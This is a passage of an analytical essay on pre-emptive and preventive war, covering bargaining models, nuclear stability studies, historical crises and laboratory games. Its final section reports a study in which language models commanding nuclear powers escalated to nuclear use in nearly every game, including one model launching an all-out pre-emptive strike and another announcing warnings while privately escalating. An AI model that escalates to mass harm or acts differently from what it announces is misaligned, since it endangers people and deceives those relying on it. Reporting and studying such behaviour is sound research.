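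The harmful effect of repetition is surprising, because in the RAND model the threat of later punishment can sustain restraint if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. Fearon gives a reason this threat might fail when attacks are possible. He imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back but prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Neither can deter the other by threatening to punish him later, because the victim of a successful shot would be dead and unable to retaliate.

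### When no peaceful bargain can hold

Fearon turned the gunslingers' problem into a condition for war between two states, A and B, that are dividing a prize. Let p_f be A's chance of winning if it attacks first, and p_s its chance if B does. The costs of war to the two sides, as shares of the prize, are c_A and c_B. A will keep the peace only if its share is at least p_f − c_A, and B only if its share is at least 1 − p_s − c_B. No division can satisfy both if

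p_f − p_s > c_A + c_B

Suppose war would cost each side 10% of the prize. If a state has a 55% chance of winning when it strikes first and a 45% chance when its rival does, it needs at least 45% of the prize to keep the peace, so an even split works. If those chances are 65% and 35%, it needs at least 55%, and so does its rival. Both would still prefer an even split to war, but neither could trust the other to respect it.

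Fearon's two states can know everything about each other, so more information would not help them. If they have private doubts, peace can fail at a much smaller first-strike advantage. With an even split and the same costs, Fearon's condition allows peace if striking first adds up to 20 percentage points to a state's chance of winning. Because of fear, the even-odds test allows it only if the gain is less than 10 points.

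His condition applies only when attacking improves the odds of victory. If attacking merely takes fewer resources than defending, the states have less room for agreement, but the gunslingers' problem does not arise. New weapons may also make total victory and total defeat more likely and stalemate less likely. That could make war less attractive to states that care mostly about survival.

Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. European leaders in 1914 apparently held extreme views about the benefits of attacking first, but they had lived at peace with the same military technology until that July. They began to worry about striking first only late in the crisis, and its political disadvantages weighed against it to the end. Fearon thought it more plausible that a first-strike advantage leaves less room for agreement, which makes other problems, such as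 bluffing about willingness to fight, more likely to end in war.

Preventive war has a similar structure in his account. Suppose a prize is worth 1 a year for ever and each year counts for less than the one before, so that owning it outright is worth 10. A declining state has a 50% chance of winning a war now but only a 20% chance from next year, and it would lose 1 by fighting. War now is worth 4 to it. Even if its rival gives up the whole prize for this year, the rival will take 90% of it every year afterwards, so peace is worth only 1.9. The declining state attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even if it has no fear of being attacked. Both sides can agree about the balance of power, and the rising one may want to limit its own growth to avoid the war. A surprise attack shifts power within hours, and Powell (2006) groups first-strike advantages with other problems in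 which large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining break down.

Fearon also doubted that the stag hunt was a good model of pre-emptive war. He thought that two states that wanted only to match each other's choice should be able to settle it by talking. Baliga and Sjöström reply, in effect, that states always face more than a coordination problem, because each must allow for a small chance that the other is an aggressor. In one version of their model, governments must mobilise before they can attack, so not mobilising visibly commits a government to peace. The most peaceful governments will accept the risk of not mobilising if aggressors are rare enough.

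A binding treaty can prevent war. If an impartial mediator proposes an even split that takes effect only when both sides sign, and both will attack if either refuses, every kind of government is willing to sign. But if one side instead makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it may demand too much because it does not know how reluctant the other is to fight, and war can follow even though a binding treaty was available.

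### Measuring weapons instead of fears

Applying Fearon's condition requires estimating the size of the first-strike advantage. RAND analysts tried to do this for nuclear forces late in the Cold War. RAND's *First-Strike Stability* defines stability as a condition in which neither superpower perceives the other as having a motive to strike first, but the analysts judged this mainly from the forces themselves. Such calculations compare how badly a country would fare if it struck first with how badly it would fare if it were struck.

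In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) found no undue instability between American and Soviet forces at the time. They warned that cutting the number of weapons would do little to improve stability and might reduce it, because the types of weapon and how each side based them mattered more.

Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to destroy one missile. If each side has 1,000 missiles with one warhead apiece, an attacker would use its entire force to destroy half of the enemy's. If each side instead has 100 missiles with ten warheads apiece, an attacker can destroy the enemy's entire force with 20 of its own missiles. A treaty that cut both sides to 50 of these missiles would not help, since 10 missiles could then destroy all 50.

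In the sequel, *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, Kent and Thaler (1990) judged stability to be robust but concluded that nationwide missile defences would generally erode it. A defence too weak to stop a full attack might still cope with retaliation by the forces an enemy had left after a first strike. They thought a limited defence might protect against accidental launches and attacks by smaller countries without eroding stability, but that the first phase of the planned American system appeared to exceed the safe level.

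These measures do not include how good peace is for each side or how likely each side thinks an attack is. If two countries' forces stayed the same, they would get the same score in a quiet year and in a desperate crisis, although Ellsberg's calculation shows that a government could rationally wait in the first case and strike in the second.

Davis, a RAND colleague, thought the calculations received too much weight. In *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (1989), Davis wrote short scenarios that led plausibly to a nuclear first strike, checked them against research on errors in human reasoning, and sorted the conclusions that would make a leader launch. Most of these conclusions involved desperation and fatalism, such as the belief that total war was inevitable and imminent, or that the enemy would almost certainly strike if one's own side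 did not.

Davis also saw a danger in war plans that called for promptly destroying the enemy's leadership and protected weapons. Such a plan is much more likely to work in a first strike than in retaliation, so in a crisis a military "requirement" could become an argument for pre-emption. He conceded that nobody could validate models of such decisions empirically. He also saw some reason for optimism, since technical military calculations rarely overawe political leaders.

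### Rivals that can always retaliate

Even when both sides have a secure second strike, a leader who thinks war is nearly certain might still prefer to start it. Powell (1989) examined this argument in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* by studying games that are completely stable even though striking first brings an advantage. He identified four general conditions that ensure this stability and concluded that strategists had focused too narrowly on the first-strike advantage, which is only one of several interacting factors. According to Fearon, Powell argued that Schelling's reciprocal fear does not arise between rational adversaries.

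This can be reconciled with the games in which small private errors lead to war. In those games, fear spreads from governments that would attack even a rival they knew to be peaceful. If retaliation would ruin any attacker, there may be no such governments, and slightly less aggressive ones would then have no one to fear. A secure second strike would then both reduce the reward for attacking and stop the chain of suspicion from starting. A mistaken launch would still be possible, and in Schelling's warning-system model the risk of mistakes is enough for alarm on one side to increase alarm on the other.

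### Telling the models apart

| | Prisoner's dilemma race | Bargaining model | Secure-second-strike model | Fear-driven model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Motive to act** | Acting pays, whatever the rival does | A surprise attack is worth more than any share the rival could safely concede | Weak, since the attacker would still suffer retaliation | The rival may be about to act |
| **What each side knows** | The same risks and rewards as its rival | Its rival's strength and aims | That no first strike can prevent retaliation | Its own motives or estimates, but not its rival's |
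| **Effect of better information** | None, unless it changes how either side judges the risks; news that the race is close may increase risk-taking | None, if the first-strike advantage is too large | Reassuring if it confirms that both forces would survive | Reassuring if both sides can see it and it shows that both will wait |
| **Remedy implied** | Make winning worth less or racing cost more, and enforce limits | Reduce the first-strike advantage or find a guarantor | Protect the retaliatory forces | Visible restraint, a binding treaty, longer warning |

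The most direct way to tell a prisoner's dilemma from a race driven by fear is to see how a government responds to reliable news that its rival has stopped. A government in a prisoner's dilemma keeps racing, while one that was racing out of fear slows down. Such news is rare, but internal government documents allow an indirect test. Frightened officials should argue mostly about whether the rival will hold back, which officials in a prisoner's dilemma have no need to estimate. The British memorandum on the Seistan railway left out the case in which neither side built, which fits a prisoner's dilemma.

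Another test is how countries respond when a surprise attack would hurt them less. Suppose a country finds a way to recover faster from such an attack, while attacking remains as profitable as before for both sides. This should make no difference in a prisoner's dilemma or under Fearon's condition, which depend on what an attacker gains, but it should make a frightened country more willing to wait. Cases where only the victim's losses change will be hard to find, since many measures that help a country survive a surprise attack also protect it from retaliation.

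Timing helps distinguish wars caused by fear from wars caused by a large first-strike advantage. Weapons and geography usually change slowly, so if they alone made peace impossible, war should follow soon after the technology arrives. Fear can grow within days, even when the weapons stay the same, as each side goes on alert in response to the other.

In a technology race, the strongest evidence would be how the leader changes its safety precautions when it learns how far behind its rival is. If Armstrong and colleagues are right, the leader should take more care when the gap is wide and less when it is narrow, even if it has no doubt about the rival's intentions. If fear of those intentions is the main cause, a verifiable promise from the rival to slow down should matter more than the size of the gap. Governments' public statements are weaker evidence, because a government that is racing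 for the prize has good reason to claim that its rival left it no choice.

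## How often have states struck first out of fear?

Governments that start wars nearly always claim to be defending themselves. The political scientist Richard Betts (2003) points out in *Striking First* that attackers always call an attack preventive or pre-emptive and victims always call it aggression. Researchers therefore need evidence beyond the attackers' stated reasons to find out how often fear has led to war.

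### Counting pre-emptive wars

*Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), by the political scientist Dan Reiter, is the best-known attempt to count pre-emptive wars. Reiter examined the wars between states since 1815 and called a war pre-emptive only if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked in the near future. He did not count wars that broke out mainly because the attacker wanted to fight before its rival grew stronger. He found three pre-emptive wars: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and the Six-Day War of 1967.

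Reiter thought such wars were rare partly because leaders know that a crisis can push both sides towards striking first, and use diplomacy to avoid wars they don't want. RAND's *Striking First* (2006) takes another reason from his work, which is that a government planning an attack usually hides it, so its victim seldom gets the chance to strike first. Betts thinks it would have been reasonable for American forces to attack the Japanese carriers on their way to Pearl Harbor in 1941, but the Americans did not detect them. He adds that even visible preparations rarely prove that a state plans to attack, since it may be mobilising only out of fear.

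*The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (Lindley 2006) gives a much higher figure, classing between 19% and 33% of the 79 major interstate wars from 1816 to 1997 as pre-emptive or preventive, with a best estimate of 29%. Lindley combined the two types because the databases he used do not record how imminent a threat was. They do record which side made the first large attack and which side wanted to overturn the status quo. He reasoned that a state content with the status quo would attack only if it felt compelled to.

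| Number of wars, and whether Lindley counts them | Target wanted change | Target was content |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker wanted change** | 9 (possibly) | 53 (no) |
| **Attacker was content** | 15 (yes) | 2 (probably) |

The 15 clear cases make up 19% of the total, and adding the 11 doubtful ones brings the share to 33%. Lindley based his estimate of 29% on how strong the attackers were. States that attacked to change the status quo, against a target content with it, had on average 70% of the two sides' combined power. The attackers in the 15 clear cases averaged only 45%, which suggested to him that they were desperate. The doubtful attackers averaged about 52%, so he estimated that eight of the 11 should be counted with the clear cases. But a weak attacker may be overconfident rather than desperate, and its weakness does not show whether it expected to be attacked next week or in ten years.

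The two studies reach different totals mostly because they count different things. Lindley's 15 clear cases include Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956, both of which RAND classes as preventive. They also include Italy's seizure of Libya from the Ottoman Empire in 1911, which looks more like a war for gain, and the American war in Vietnam, which Lindley admits many analysts would hesitate to include.

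The two studies also differ on individual wars. Only one of Reiter's three cases, the Six-Day War, is among Lindley's 15. The First World War counts as an ordinary war of aggression under Lindley's rules, because the databases list Austria-Hungary as both the attacker and the side that wanted change. The databases treat China's entry into the Korean War as part of a war that North Korea started, so it has no separate listing.

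Lindley's figure is also unreliable as a count of preventive wars. RAND lists eight preventive wars that great powers have started since 1792. Five of these have their own entries in Lindley's data, but only two are among his 15 clear cases, and for one of those, the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, he and RAND name different sides as the attacker.

Some of the disagreement may be impossible to settle. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a report for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, mentions one historian who described nearly all such wars as preventive and another who called the same wars pre-emptive. It also suggests that people forget these wars because they don't want to accept that dictators had real fears or admit that democracies have planned to attack first. If so, Reiter's total may be too low, but a fair recount would probably add more preventive wars than pre-emptive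 ones.

### What leaders believed in 1914, 1950 and 1967

In July 1914, German generals thought they could defeat either France or Russia but would struggle to fight both at once. They planned to beat France quickly, while Russia was still mobilising, and then send the army east. Russian mobilisation therefore threatened the plan even if Russia did not intend to attack. Russian leaders knew that Germany could mobilise faster, so they did not dare wait until they were sure German mobilisation had begun. The Tsar ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. The next day Germany demanded that Russia stop, and on 1 August it declared war on Russia.

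Germany and Russia were each roughly right about what the other could do. Germany could mobilise faster, and Russia was mobilising. The Tsar had promised the Kaiser that his troops would take no provocative action while talks continued, but Germany couldn't check whether he meant it. But both governments badly overestimated the advantage of attacking. According to RAND, almost all European armies believed that offence was superior, even though recent wars had shown how much machine guns and barbed wire helped defenders.

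Fear of imminent attack was probably not the main cause of the First World War. German leaders also wanted to fight before Russia became stronger, and some scholars think the great powers were mostly honouring their alliances. If Russia had stopped mobilising, the German army would have had less reason to hurry, but the generals who thought war with Russia was inevitable would still have preferred to fight it soon.

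China's fear in 1950 was less urgent. American-led forces crossed into North Korea in October and advanced towards the Chinese border, and the US Navy was already patrolling the strait between China and Taiwan. Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, argued that if the Americans took all of Korea, China would have to guard a long frontier for years without knowing when an attack would come. This was a fear about readiness, because American troops on the border could have attacked at short notice. But the motive was also at least partly preventive, because the danger Zhou described might last for years.

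Betts thinks the Americans almost certainly would not have attacked China. President Truman's later conduct supports this. He refused to extend the war to China even after Chinese troops had seriously defeated his army, and in April 1951 he dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who had publicly pressed for a wider war. But Chinese leaders could not have known in October 1950 how Truman would behave, and could see only that an army whose commander was openly hostile to them was approaching their border.

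Israel's attack in June 1967 is the case scholars most often accept as pre-emptive. Betts considers it the only pre-emptive war that was clearly justified. He thinks Egypt's closure of the Straits of Tiran and the political rhetoric of the time were about as strong as circumstantial evidence of a coming attack gets. Israel also could not wait long, because it had to call up its reserves to match the Arab armies, and keeping so many workers in uniform might have ruined the economy. In Ellsberg's terms, each day of waiting made peace worth less to Israel and so lowered its critical probability.

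In June 1967, Israeli leaders were right that Egypt had the forces in place to attack and had considered using them, but they were probably wrong if they thought an attack was only days away. Egyptian commanders had prepared an air attack for late May, but President Nasser called it off. In early June he told them to expect an Israeli strike within days, and he apparently meant to absorb it. Menachem Begin, who was in the Israeli cabinet at the time, said in 1982 that the Egyptian troops in Sinai did not prove that Nasser had been about to attack.

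In one of Reiter's three cases, leaders had several motives that are hard to separate. In another, they acted on a fear that was almost certainly mistaken, and in the third, on a reasonable fear that was probably mistaken about the timing. In all three, leaders judged the rival's forces more accurately than its intentions.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, striking nuclear facilities, nuclear scientists and senior military commanders. It called the attacks "pre-emptive" because Iran was "closer than ever to obtaining a nuclear weapon", according to a British parliamentary briefing reproduced in Tax Research UK's *The House of Commons Library on the Iran/Israel conflict* (2025). Iran said its nuclear programme was peaceful. A country close to obtaining a weapon is not yet about to use it, so Israel's stated reason was preventive rather than pre-emptive. The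 United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites later that month.

The two governments were negotiating again by early 2026. On 27 February, the Omani foreign minister, who was mediating, said that Iran had agreed to stop stockpiling the nuclear material needed for a bomb. The United States and Israel attacked the next day. Their opening strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026), and Iran retaliated against Israel and countries that host American bases. Six months after the strikes, fighting had resumed and the United States and Iran were not holding talks to end it, according to the House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* (2026).

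American officials did claim that they had pre-empted an attack. RFE/RL's *US Says Iran Rejected Nuclear Offer Before Preemptive Strikes* reports that they cited intelligence of a possible Iranian missile strike and said that acting before the missiles could be launched would mean far fewer casualties. They said Iran might fire either pre-emptively or in response to an attack. If their account is true, it fits Schelling's model closely, because the United States struck first partly because it thought Iran might do the same.

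Other accounts contradict the claim. The day after the strikes began, Pentagon briefers told congressional staff that Iran had not been planning to strike American forces unless Israel attacked it first, according to CNN reporting relayed by Inquisitr's *Pentagon Reveals Shocking Information Regarding Trump's Attack On Iran* (2026). If so, the immediate danger to American forces depended on whether Israel, an American ally, attacked, and persuading Israel to wait might have removed that danger without a war. Just Security's *The United Kingdom's Use of Force Against Iran* argues that no Iranian attack was imminent even on the broadest understanding of self-defence.

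President Trump also used "imminent" for threats that were years away. He said Iran was developing missiles that could "soon" reach the United States. PolitiFact's *Trump launches Iran strikes with unproven statements* (2026) points out that the Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated in May 2025 that Iran could have such a missile by 2035 if it chose to pursue one. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Questions cloud Trump's case for war against Iran* said Iran's nuclear programme was still not close to producing a weapon, according to intelligence assessments.

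More evidence supports the preventive motive. The officials who briefed reporters acknowledged that a short-term agreement might have been possible, but said it would not have dealt with the long-term threat from Iran's missiles and nuclear programme. So proof that Iran was not about to attack probably would not have stopped the war. Prevention may not fully explain the war either. Trump called on Iranians to overthrow their government, and the US military's first published list of targets did not mention nuclear sites.

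The public evidence for an imminent Iranian attack is weak. However, outsiders have not seen the intelligence, and the Office of Net Assessment's report warns that stopping a threat may destroy the evidence that it existed.

Iran had better grounds for fear than either attacker. Its enemies had bombed it eight months earlier and wanted to destroy the missiles it would need to retaliate. It still did not strike first, probably because it had little to gain. Iranian missiles could hurt American forces but could not disarm them, and firing first would have ended any chance of the talks succeeding.

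### Crises in which nobody struck

In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy's military chiefs wanted to bomb them before the missiles were ready to fire. This would have been a preventive attack, but the crisis soon created a danger of pre-emption too. The US Strategic Air Command went to its highest alert short of war, and Soviet leaders had to consider whether the United States was preparing to attack.

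Doubt about whether a strike would work helped to restrain Kennedy. The general planning the strike told him that it could destroy at most about 90% of the known missiles, and there might be others that the Americans had not found. A naval blockade let him put pressure on the Soviet Union while keeping the option of bombing the sites later. The Americans thought there were about 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, when there were more than 40,000, and did not know that these troops had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion.

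Domestic politics pushed Kennedy toward a tough response. RAND notes that his administration expected to suffer badly in the coming elections if it seemed soft on the Soviet Union. Moral objections to a surprise air strike also carried weight, and the president's brother Robert compared such a strike to Pearl Harbor.

Fidel Castro proposed a nuclear first strike when he expected an American attack within three days. He wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that if the Americans invaded Cuba, the Soviet Union should not give them the chance to use nuclear weapons first. Khrushchev rejected the idea because it would have started a nuclear world war. He had some reason to fear waiting, because the United States had far more nuclear weapons and might have been able to destroy most of the Soviet force by attacking first. But a Soviet first strike would still have left the Americans with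 enough weapons to devastate his country.

On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israel's leaders learned that Egypt and Syria would attack within hours. The air force wanted to strike first, but Prime Minister Golda Meir refused, mainly because she thought Israel would need American help and might not get it if it appeared to have started the war. RAND treats the decision as a case in which political costs outweighed a considerable military advantage. Israel eventually drove back both armies, but only after heavy losses. A state can therefore be almost certain that an attack is coming and still decide to wait, if it can survive being attacked first and waiting keeps its allies on its side.

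The Soviet alarm of 1983 is harder to interpret. For two years, Soviet intelligence officers abroad had been under orders to watch for signs of a surprise nuclear attack, and the United States was about to deploy missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. In early November, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer, in which its staff practised the procedures for moving from conventional to nuclear war. Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert.

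Historians and intelligence analysts disagree about how frightened the Soviet leadership was. In a 1984 estimate, the CIA judged that Soviet leaders had not seen a real danger of imminent war. A presidential advisory board criticised that judgement in 1990 and concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), argues from Soviet-bloc records that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack and that their military knew Able Archer was an exercise. The higher alert is better documented than any fear among the leaders who would have had to order a strike, so it is safer to treat Able Archer as a case of military precaution than to claim that war was hours away.

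The American response matters whichever view is right. Leonard Perroots, the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe, noticed the Soviet alert and advised against raising the American one. In Schelling's warning-system model, alarm compounds only if each side reacts to the other's. If one side doesn't react, the multiplier is 1 and the original shock does not grow. The advisory board thought Perroots had made the right decision, but had acted on instinct, without knowing how worried the Soviets might be.

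### Why one false alarm did not start a war

Six weeks before Able Archer, on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that he did not expect a real attack to begin with only five missiles, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missile exhaust.

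A hypothetical example shows why his reasoning was sound. Suppose the chance of an American attack on any given night is 1 in 10,000, and the system never misses a real attack but raises a false alarm on 1 night in 1,000. An alarm then has only a 9% chance of being real, because false alarms are ten times as common as attacks. If only 1 real attack in 50 would begin with so few missiles, the chance falls to 0.2%.

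The same alarm would be much more dangerous in a crisis. If the officer thought there was a 1 in 100 chance of attack that night, the alarm would raise his estimate to 91%. It would still be about 17% after he allowed for the small number of missiles. Petrov's alarm came at a tense time, a few weeks after Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner, but the two countries were not in a direct confrontation like the one over Cuba. The incident is therefore poor evidence of what would happen if a warning system failed when both sides already expected war.

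Petrov did not have the authority to launch missiles, so a different report from him would not necessarily have led to war. His superiors would also have had reasons to wait. By 1983, the Soviet Union had missiles in hardened silos and on submarines, and five American missiles could not have destroyed them all. Waiting would have been terrible if the attack had been real, but the country could still have retaliated.

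### What the record can show

Reiter's count measures how many wars began pre-emptively. It cannot show how often frightened governments attack, because nobody has a list of all the times leaders seriously expected an imminent attack, including those that ended quietly. The famous cases are a poor substitute for such a list, since historians mostly remember crises that led to war or came close to it.

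Pre-emptive war may be rare because fear of an attack is only a weak motive for striking first. Israel in 1973 and Iran in 2026 both had strong reasons to expect an attack, and both waited. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* argues that the advantage of striking first rarely exceeds the costs of war. Political damage reduces that advantage further, as it did for Meir. Leaders who have any doubt about the other side's plans must also weigh the certain harm of attacking against an attack that may never come.

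The other explanation is that governments recognise the danger and work to avoid it. The superpowers spent heavily on submarines and hardened silos, which made waiting safer. In 1962, Kennedy chose to blockade Cuba, which gave Khrushchev time to back down. If precautions like these are why pre-emptive wars are rare, the record is a poor guide to how rivals who have not taken them will behave.

Both explanations are probably partly true. In these cases, fear rarely led a state to attack if it could survive the first blow, as Israel could in 1973 and both superpowers could by 1983. But in 1914 and 1967, leaders believed that a delay of days or weeks could mean losing the war or winning it with much heavier losses. This is consistent with the models, in which the same level of fear can have very different effects depending on how much worse it is to be attacked first. However, a handful of cases,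 chosen partly because they are well known, cannot establish how large that effect is.

Counting wars also ignores how destructive each one was. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera thinks Reiter's list is too short, but he also argues that pre-emptive wars have been devastating and could happen again. If the First World War belongs on the list, pre-emption, which accounts for about one war in 25, helped cause one of the deadliest wars in history.

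The record is thinnest for nuclear war. No state has launched a pre-emptive nuclear attack in the 77 years since the Soviet Union became the second country to test a nuclear weapon. If the risk had been the same every year, this would rule out an annual chance above about 3.8% at the 95% confidence level. But a 3.8% annual chance would still mean roughly a one in three chance of such an attack within a decade.

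## What do people and AI models do in experiments?

Historians can't observe what Israel would have done in June 1967 if Egypt had been unable to attack, but experimenters can test a similar question with a game. They let two people harm each other, then remove one person's ability to do so and see whether the other still strikes. If the strikes stop, fear was causing them, because someone motivated by greed or malice would have just as much reason to strike a harmless opponent.

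### The red button

In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) designed the simplest of these games, the pre-emptive strike game, to show that people will attack out of fear alone. Two players each have a red button, and each player gets 1,500 points if neither presses. According to *What Lies Beneath*, Hey Sigmund's popular account of the study, pressing the button takes 100 points from the player and 1,000 from the opponent, and disables the opponent's button. Nobody can gain points by attacking a peaceful opponent, so the only selfish reason to press is to stop the opponent from pressing first.

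| Your points | Opponent waits | Opponent goes for the button |
|---|---|---|
| **You wait** | 1,500 | 500 |
| **You go for the button** | 1,400 | 950 on average |

If both go for the button, only the faster one succeeds and ends up with 1,400, while the other ends up with 500. The 950 is the average for each if both are equally likely to be faster.

A player who strikes needlessly loses 100 points. If the opponent strikes, waiting leaves a player with 450 fewer points than trying to strike too. Ellsberg's formula therefore gives a critical probability of 100 ÷ (100 + 450), or about 18%. For a player who is sure of being faster, it is 10%.

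Most players struck when they thought their opponent could attack, according to Hey Sigmund. Simunovic and colleagues wrote more cautiously of a "significant proportion".

Simunovic's thesis on this research, *The Preemptive Strike Game*, is too hard on the players. It describes staying passive as clearly the better choice and suggests that people strike even when it is unreasonable to expect an attack. But if half of all opponents go for the button, a player who strikes can expect 1,175 points and one who waits can expect 1,000. Waiting is better only if fewer than about 18% of opponents attack, and if most of them did, the players who struck had judged the danger correctly. Pairs still did badly when both players went for the button, sharing 1,900 points instead of the 3,000 they would have shared if both had waited.

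Players struck more often than Schelling's first model predicts and less often than Chassang and Padró i Miquel's test for strategic risk predicts. Schelling's model predicts no strikes here unless players think there is at least an 18% chance of an irrational attack. The strategic risk test predicts that everybody will strike. For peace to hold when players have small private doubts, it would have to be worth more than 1,400 + 950 − 500 = 1,850 points, and it is worth only 1,500. If most players struck, their behavior was somewhat closer to the second prediction. Some of those who waited may have done so because they disliked hurting a stranger, which the points do not measure.

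By the same test, if an opponent is equally likely to wait or attack, waiting is the better choice only when pressing the button deducts more than about 333 points, instead of 100. If fear works as it does in the models, raising the deduction above that level should sharply reduce attacks, even though attacking a peaceful opponent loses points at either level.

### Ruling out malice

A player might also press the button out of spite, since an attack costs the opponent ten times as much as it costs the attacker. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) tested this with 176 participants. A player whose opponent has no button has nothing to fear, so one who attacks anyway must have another motive, such as spite. The study confirmed an earlier finding that people attack in this game out of fear rather than spite.

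Both this study and the 2013 one also sorted players into "minimal groups", which have no history and mean almost nothing to their members. People often favour their own group even then, but players were no more likely to attack someone from the other group than someone from their own. The opponent's ability to attack was enough to frighten players, even when the opponent was not an outsider.

In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) used harsher payoffs and a longer game. Two players build up earnings over many rounds, and in any round one can "deactivate" the other. The victim loses everything earned so far, earns much less from then on and can no longer retaliate, so the attacker is safe for the rest of the game.

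A player who trusts a rival has more savings to lose as the game goes on. If players earned 10 points a round, a victim would lose 20 points of savings after two rounds and 200 after twenty, though by then the victim would also have fewer future earnings to lose. The victim also can't punish the attacker later, which is the problem Fearon's gunslingers faced.

Abbink and de Haan ran four versions of the game to separate spite, fear of other people's spite, and trust. They found no pure spite, but players strongly feared it from others. They also found that mutual trust could considerably reduce hostility.

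In Baliga and Sjöström's arms race, a few truly aggressive players start the spiral. This experiment suggests that it can start without them, as long as players believe that such aggressors might exist. A player who is attacked by a frightened opponent will probably take the attack as proof that they do. Showing a frightened opponent that you bear no malice may not be enough to calm them, because you might still attack out of fear.

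### Fear between groups, and fear of decline

People often make sacrifices to help their own group, but researchers had struggled to find what reliably makes them pay to harm another one. In *What Makes People Go to War?*, Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk (2015) found that they could systematically provoke this aggression in a laboratory. They concluded that defensive intentions motivate people both to retaliate and to attack pre-emptively. This matters for applying the button game to wars, because soldiers and taxpayers make sacrifices for a whole group, and each could leave the fighting to others.

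Researchers have also found it easier to produce preventive attacks in the laboratory than to count them in history. In the experiment in *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022), a rising power makes an offer in each of two stages, and a declining power accepts it or fights. The rising power's chance of winning a war increases between the stages. There were fewer wars when this increase was smaller and when the rising power could commit itself to a later offer. Fearon's theory predicts both results.

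Communication also made war less likely, which is more surprising, because talking does not make the rising power's promises enforceable. People seem to give such promises some weight anyway. By contrast, participants in Yoder and Haynes's test of Kydd's model cooperated less than predicted, so theories that assume fully rational players do not consistently overpredict either war or peace.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

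Researchers have also begun to put language models in the role of leaders. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash command rival nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intended action and then privately chose its actual one. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time.

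In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side chose limited nuclear use or something more extreme. The other game, between two copies of GPT-5.2, lasted 40 turns, and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

| Share of its games in which the model reached | Limited nuclear use or beyond | A threat to destroy cities or beyond | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
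| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The first column somewhat overstates how readily the models used nuclear weapons, because two of the options beyond limited use are only threats. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, because the simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. Both times, GPT-5.2 had chosen something slightly or considerably less drastic.

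Eight of the 30 options were concessions, the mildest being a symbolic gesture of restraint. The models chose none of them, even when they were losing. The most accommodating choice any model made was to return its forces to their original positions, which accounted for about 7% of all choices.

The game's rules explain part of this escalation. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A model trying to win therefore had a reason to escalate whether or not it feared its rival, as in a prisoner's dilemma. These games also had no version in which the rival was unable to attack, like the one-sided button game, so nobody can tell how much of the escalation came from fear.

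Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. It reached limited nuclear use or beyond in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. It won none of the open-ended games against other models and 75% of those with deadlines. In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's terms, a deadline lowers the value of peace because fewer peaceful turns remain. The deadline games also had more frightening stories, such as a plot to overthrow the model's government, which may have contributed. Payne acknowledges that the two effects can't be fully separated.

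### Did the models fear a first strike?

Payne built one scenario around this fear, telling each model that its rival was preparing a massive nuclear attack, that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that failing to act pre-emptively meant certain destruction. The three models responded very differently.

In one game, GPT-5.2 announced a final nuclear warning three turns in a row while gradually increasing its actual use of nuclear weapons. Its opponent, Gemini, took the threat seriously and reasoned that the announcements were cover for the last preparations. On the fourth turn, Gemini wrote, "The window for preemptive action is closing," and launched an all-out attack. Its motive was pre-emptive in the strict sense, and it stated its fear of an imminent attack in its own reasoning.

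Playing against Gemini, Claude doubted the warning, noting that its intelligence was only "moderate with significant gaps" and that acting on a mistake could start the war it was trying to prevent. Three turns later, it wrote that both sides might be misreading defensive preparations as preparations for a first strike, and it chose to de-escalate. Gemini also de-escalated, but Claude then gradually increased the pressure and won the game, so its early restraint did not prove that Gemini was safe.

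GPT-5.2 held back in early rounds, even though it was told that survival required striking first. Once the deadline was enforced, it escalated to a final nuclear warning, and an accident turned the warning into all-out war.

The scenario gave the models a reason to strike first, so it is weak evidence that they would invent one. It is better evidence of how they treat a frightening report. All three models received much the same warning, and only one questioned its reliability before deciding what to do, as Petrov did in 1983.

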